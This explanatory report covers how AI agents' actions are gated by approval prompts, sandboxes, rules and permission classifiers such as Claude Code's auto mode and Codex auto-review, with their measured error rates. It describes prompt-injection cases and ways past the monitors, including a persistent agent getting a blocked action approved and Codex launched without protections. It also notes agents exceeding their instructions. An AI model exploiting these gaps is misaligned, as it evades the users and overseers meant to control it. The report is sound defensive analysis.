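Weng's Consent Integrity is a set of four requirements for agents that run commands. A trusted program must build the approval prompt from the real action. The prompt must include every fact that matters for security, such as data leaving the computer or files being permanently deleted. The prompt and the answer must travel through a channel that the agent can't alter or imitate. Only the approved action may run under that approval.

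No program can work out the effects of every possible command, so Weng proposes a weaker guarantee that software could meet. The trusted program reports every danger it can detect, and it marks anything it can't interpret as "uninspectable" instead of letting it through. It also reads the contents of scripts and decodes disguised text where it can.

Weng built a prototype and tested it on two public collections of commands. The first contains 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary programs. The prototype identified a specific danger in 405 of them, marked 792 as uninspectable and let 133 (10%) through without a prompt. The second contains 28,798 examples of normal use. The prototype asked for approval for 95.9% of these and marked 87% as uninspectable.

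A programmer who saw that many prompts would soon stop reading them. The "uninspectable" label would also be a poor warning, since it appeared on 87% of the normal commands but only 60% of the harmful ones. Real use might produce fewer prompts, because the collection counts every example once, while programmers mostly use a few familiar commands. The main way to reduce the prompts is to add more programs to a trusted list, but all 133 missed commands used programs already on it.

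The prototype also doesn't force every action to pass through the trusted program or provide the protected channel for prompts. The guarantee depends on both, which Weng assumes are in place. Weng didn't test the prototype with a real agent or with people.

### The Verifiable Action Card for web pages

In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to agents that use a web browser. A web page can label a button "Save draft" even though clicking it sends money. Just before the agent clicks, their software reads the underlying form to find the real destination, recipient and amount. It displays these in the browser's own window, where the web page can't change them, and makes "Deny" the most prominent choice.

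The card also shows whether the recipient and amount came from the user's instruction or from the page. If the user never mentioned the recipient, the card marks the action as high risk. When the browser sends the form, the software compares the details again and stops if the recipient or amount has changed. This binding is narrower than Agent Step-Up's, which covers every argument, including the text of a message.

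Irshad and colleagues tested a working browser on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks, using several language models. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no approval step, 72% with a conventional prompt based on the button's label, and never with the card. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks with the card, about the same as without it, and the card didn't block any of those tasks.

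The simulated user refused every action that the card marked as high risk, so the result of zero shows that the software marked every attack that got that far as high risk, but not that people would heed the warning. With the conventional prompt, the simulated user refused only if the label included something alarming that the task didn't. Some of the difference between 72% and zero may therefore come from the different refusal rules.

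The evidence that the card prevents later changes is also limited. One of the attacks changed the recipient after approval, and the software stopped it, but Irshad and colleagues left systematic tests of such pages for future work. The card can't help when a page merely gives the agent false information to repeat, or when someone has persuaded the user to request the harmful action.

The three designs were built for different situations, and their tests left different gaps:

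| Design | Actions it covers | Who approved in the tests | Left unbuilt or untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Step-Up | Anything sent through the gateway | Simulated people and 15 language models | Attacks on the computer's display |
| Consent Integrity | Commands on a computer | Nobody; software classified the commands | The protected channel, and control over every action |
| Verifiable Action Card | Forms and buttons on web pages | A simulated user who refused high-risk actions | Systematic tests of pages that change after approval |

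### A true prompt about a false account

None of these designs can verify that an account number belongs to the right company. In the coach payment, the agent was set to pay the account in the thief's email, so an accurate approval prompt would have shown that account, and effect binding would have ensured the money went there.

The secretary would still have been better off with a trusted prompt. Agent Step-Up would have shown her the account number and marked it as new. The agent's note that the details were "confirmed" would have appeared in the box for untrusted text. A version of the Verifiable Action Card for payments could also have shown that the number didn't come from her instruction. She would have had two or three reasons to be suspicious, whereas the original prompt gave her none.

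She might not have acted on the warnings, because the account number would have looked ordinary. When the trusted prompt openly displayed a plausible but wrong value, such as an account number with two digits swapped, the language models caught 88% of the attacks, their lowest rate for any of the eight types. They could also compare that value with the correct one in the user's request, which the secretary didn't have. A real change of bank would have produced the same warnings as the theft, so she would still have needed to ring the coach company to find out which it was.

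## Which decisions should still go to the person?

Even an accurate approval prompt does little good if it is the fiftieth of the day. To save people's attention for the prompts that matter, designers can replace the rest by confining the agent so that most of its actions do little harm, writing fixed rules, asking the person to approve a whole plan at once, or letting a permission classifier decide.

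### Confining the agent

A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by ordinary software, on the files and network addresses a program can reach. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, runs in one. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with no network access and can usually access only the folder it is working in. These limits hold even if an attacker deceives the model, so a hijacked agent that finds a password in that folder can't send it anywhere.

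Confining an agent to a sandbox removes most approval prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval.

A confined agent can still delete the project it is supposed to edit, or write faulty code that somebody later runs elsewhere. Confinement also can't make a payment or an email safe, because both have to reach the outside world. A school secretary could let a confined agent draft all her letters, but she would need some other check before it sent them.

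Somebody also has to set the limits and adjust them for each new task, and people who find this tiresome may remove the sandbox. Software can set the limits instead, but it makes mistakes. The 2026 paper *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tested models that predict which permissions a task needs. A small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and Claude Haiku did so in 11%. Those tasks either fail or prompt the person again. Claude Haiku interrupted less often but left agents with more unneeded access than the small model did.

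### Writing fixed rules

When an action matches a pattern, a fixed rule allows it, refuses it or sends it to the person, and no argument from an attacker can change which of these happens. OpenAI, for example, lets its own staff's Codex connect to expected websites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

But the rule checks how an action is written and can miss what it does. For instance, a user can make Claude Code ask before it publishes code, but Anthropic warns that the rule matches only commands that begin in a certain way. The same command written differently runs without the user being asked.

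Many sensible rules can't be written as patterns. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the plain-language security instructions that programmers write for Claude Code. An automated count found a matching built-in control for 16.6% of them, and manual checks suggested the true share was much lower. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which the permission patterns don't inspect.

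Users have to write the rules and keep them narrow. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command that began with the word "python", which lets an agent run almost anything. One person's settings allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with the protections turned off.

### Approving a whole plan

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent investigates a task and writes a plan before it edits the project. Anthropic says the user can edit the plan, send it back, or accept it. After accepting it, the user can review each edit or leave the rest to auto mode.

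Asking the person to approve a plan catches misunderstandings before they cause harm, and users reject plans far more often than individual requests. The person has to read only one document carefully, though they might skim a long plan.

A plan can't cover what the agent will discover later. Suppose the secretary approves a plan to compare three coach companies, book the cheapest and pay the deposit. Even if she adds that the coach must have seat belts, she can't foresee a thief's email about a new bank account. The agent also writes the plan, so a compromised agent could leave out a step. Approving the plan isn't effect binding, and later actions still need their own checks.

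### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented permission classifier. It is now the default on every plan for people who use Claude Code in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team subscribers, so it will affect many people who don't write software.

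Claude Code first applies the user's fixed rules. With a few exceptions, it then lets the agent read files and edit those in the working folder. Most other actions go to the classifier, a separate model that sees the user's messages, the agent's proposed actions and the project's written instructions.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input, so a compromised agent can't use them to justify a harmful action. It also removes the results of earlier actions, such as the text of web pages, because an attacker could have written them. Without those results, if the agent tries to cancel job 123, the classifier may have no way to check whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. A separate check scans incoming text for prompt injection and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

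By default, the classifier blocks actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage, changing live systems, and running code straight from the internet. The user can lift most of these blocks by naming the exact action. For example, the agent may overwrite the project's shared history if the user asks it to do that, but not if the user only says "Clean up the project".

No request can lift the block on sending secrets or private data to an untrusted destination. To send the data anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The block only works if the classifier recognises what the action does, and in Anthropic's March test it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Users who need a firmer guarantee can write a fixed rule, which Claude Code applies before it runs the classifier.

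When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and usually looks for a safer method. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. These prompts are rare, which should help people pay attention to them. But they also give a persistent agent a way past the classifier, since the user may approve an action that was just blocked. Anthropic gives no figures for how people answer these prompts.

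### What the error rates count

Anthropic's results come from very different groups of actions:

| Test | Result | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, March | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked | 10,000 actions by Anthropic's agents at work |
| Agents exceeding their instructions, March | 17% missed | 52 real actions |
| Attempts to send data out, March | 5.7% missed | 1,000 synthetic attempts |
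| Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, May and June | 2.4% in auto mode, 6.3% with manual approval | Flagged sessions, number not given |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, August | Misses cut from 12% to 7% | Synthetic attacks, number not given |
| Prompt injection, August | No successes | 720 attempts per model |

The 17% comes from about nine missed actions, so sampling error alone would allow a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier works in two stages: a quick check that errs towards blocking, and a slower one that reconsiders whatever the quick one flagged. Anthropic reports that the quick check alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions but would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but also let more dangerous actions through, which explains part of the 17%.

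The flagged sessions came from accounts that allowed Anthropic to use their data, and the company's safety systems selected them for signs of trouble, so they aren't a random sample. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 of the flagged manual sessions (6.3%) and 72 of the flagged auto-mode sessions (2.4%), so auto mode would have the lower percentage but more harm. Auto mode's real advantage could also be larger than the percentages suggest, but nobody can tell without knowing how many sessions the systems examined and flagged.

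Because users chose their own mode, manual sessions may also have involved riskier work, such as changes to a live database.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and kept another secret, then retested the classifier after Anthropic had improved it. The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% covers both sets, so it includes attacks that Anthropic had seen. On the secret set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. These changes would reduce a 12% miss rate to about 8%, so the improvement seems to extend to unfamiliar attacks. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither the 12% nor the 7% rate applies to everyday use.

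Anthropic commissioned the prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode. No attack succeeded. However, ten runs of one scenario provide much less information than ten different scenarios. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the result is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

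The test also shows little about the classifier itself, which had almost nothing to stop. Even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks adapted to the newer models and the classifier might succeed more often.

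### How other agents decide when to ask

Codex has a similar option. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that judges requests to act outside the sandbox. In a breakdown of 10,000 actions, this agent reviewed 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Without the reviewer, the user would have received all 720 requests.

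Unlike Claude Code's classifier, this reviewer can see the agent's visible messages and tool results. This gives it more evidence about whether an action makes sense, but can also expose it to an attacker's text. In OpenAI's tests, it caught 90.3% of synthetic actions that went too far and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three serious categories. Testers also found ways to mislead it. In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review, compared with 19.03% when the model had full access. OpenAI had released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published those results.

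Personal agents deal more often with money and messages, where a sandbox helps less. For Operator, an early web-browsing agent, OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. It required safeguards such as confirmation before the agent made a purchase, sent an email or deleted a calendar event.

OpenAI's current personal agents, called Dots, can work in the background without being asked. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) explains that they look for ways to help using tools that can read a person's apps but not change them. One tester's Dot noticed a forgotten invoice and prepared it, but sent it only after he approved. Asking for approval just before sending is sensible because an unwanted draft does little harm, while an email can't be recalled.

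Purchases have the strictest check. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that every purchase requires a security check and that the agent never gets the card details. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and confirms with something like a fingerprint, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

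Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that after the user approves a login, the Dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. A person who approves a login so the Dot can check a delivery date also lets it do anything else the account allows. Later prompts for sensitive actions reduce the risk, but only if the Dot recognises which actions are sensitive.

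In December 2025, Google described a similar division for the agent in its Chrome browser. The agent asks the user before it visits sensitive sites such as banks, signs in with a saved password, makes a purchase or sends a message. Ordinary software checks each site against a list, so asking before a visit to a bank doesn't depend on the model. Whether the agent pauses before a purchase or message depends more on the model's judgement. Google also uses a second model to reject actions that don't serve the user's goal, and hides web pages from that model to protect it from prompt injection.

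### What a person can add

Outsiders often have to guess what a user meant. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether 106 changes by office agents were within the user's instructions, and there was no clear majority on 28 of the changes. Classifiers have the same difficulty. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its classifier had missed in March, it found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A short question to the user, who knows what they meant, could settle many such cases.

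Accountability is another reason to ask. A school may want a named employee to decide whether to exclude a child from a trip, so that the parents have someone who can explain the decision and change it. This works only if the employee has the time, the facts and the power to refuse. Otherwise, as with the coach payment, the log records who clicked but not whether that person could have known the decision was wrong.

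The third reason is that a classifier makes some errors consistently. An attacker who finds a request that the classifier accepts can send it to everyone who uses the product, while people differ in what makes them suspicious. But people also share blind spots, and in Anthropic's experiment they caught almost nothing that the classifier had missed.

Better evidence can help more than another reviewer. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, created 102 tasks in which an ordinary request started a project tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a counterpart with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A person or model that reads only the command can't tell the two versions apart.

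In auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so Anthropic's might do better. They then tested Caper instead, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and gives a model a list of the effects before deciding whether to keep them. With Caper, 6.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and only 2% of their harmless counterparts were blocked. An attacker could still write a tool that runs harmlessly in the copy and does damage later, but the researchers didn't test this.

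### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which the law calls automation bias.

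The article requires oversight that suits the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts, but it doesn't require approval of every action. It is stricter when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, in which case two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

High-risk uses include hiring, school admissions and credit scoring, along with safety functions in some regulated products. The article would usually cover an agent that ranks applicants for a teaching job, but not one that books coaches for the same school. An amendment postpones the requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

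Making overseers aware of automation bias is a weak protection by itself. In the survey of coding-agent users, developers who knew of problems with agents didn't supervise them more carefully, and general warnings often change opinions more than behaviour. A company could add a paragraph about automation bias to its manual and still give staff more decisions than they can examine. The requirement for effective oversight supports a more demanding test, measuring how many wrong outputs overseers catch under normal working conditions.

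### Sorting one day's actions

Suppose a school secretary's agent can use email, files and the school's bank account. Software can let the agent act alone when she could easily undo the result or when fixed limits keep any loss small. The software should block actions that none of her tasks require and actions that need evidence nobody has obtained yet. It should ask her when the decision depends on what she wants or knows.

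| Proposed action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the inbox and draft replies | Allow | Nothing leaves the school, and she can discard a draft |
| Send parents the reminder she wrote that morning | Allow | She chose the words and recipients, and software can check that neither has changed |
| Pay the caterer's monthly bill | Allow | The school has used the account for years, and the sum is below a fixed limit |
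| Move last year's trip files to the recycle bin | Allow | She can restore them for 30 days |
| Install a program recommended by a supplier's website | Block | None of her tasks needs it |
| Send pupils' medical notes to an address missing from the school's records | Block | The disclosure would be serious and permanent |
| Pay the coach deposit to a new account | Block until someone has rung the company | Nothing on her screen can show whose account it is |
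| Choose between a cheap coach and one that returns before dark | Ask | The choice depends on what the school values |
| Tell a family that their child can't join the trip | Ask | She may know the family's circumstances, and the message can't be unsent |

She has two questions to answer and one telephone call to make. Asking her to approve the coach payment would make her responsible for it without giving her any evidence. The software should instead keep the payment blocked until she or a colleague has rung the number in the school's own records and noted the result.

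The secretary needs a way to lift the block on medical notes, because an activity centre may have a good reason to request them. She could add the centre's address to the school's records after checking it against the signed contract. If she could lift the block just by clicking "approve", a thief would only need to send a convincing email from a different address.

The rule for the caterer leaves a small risk, because someone who took over the caterer's billing system could add £20 to each invoice and stay below the limit. The secretary might notice this when she compares the monthly statement with the meals served. The school could also lower the limit if the bills varied little.

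No list covers every case. For example, if the agent has to fill in an unfamiliar form on a council website, a classifier could let it prepare the form but block submission until the secretary is free. She could then read the form alongside the questions about the coach and the family, instead of stopping work three times during the morning.
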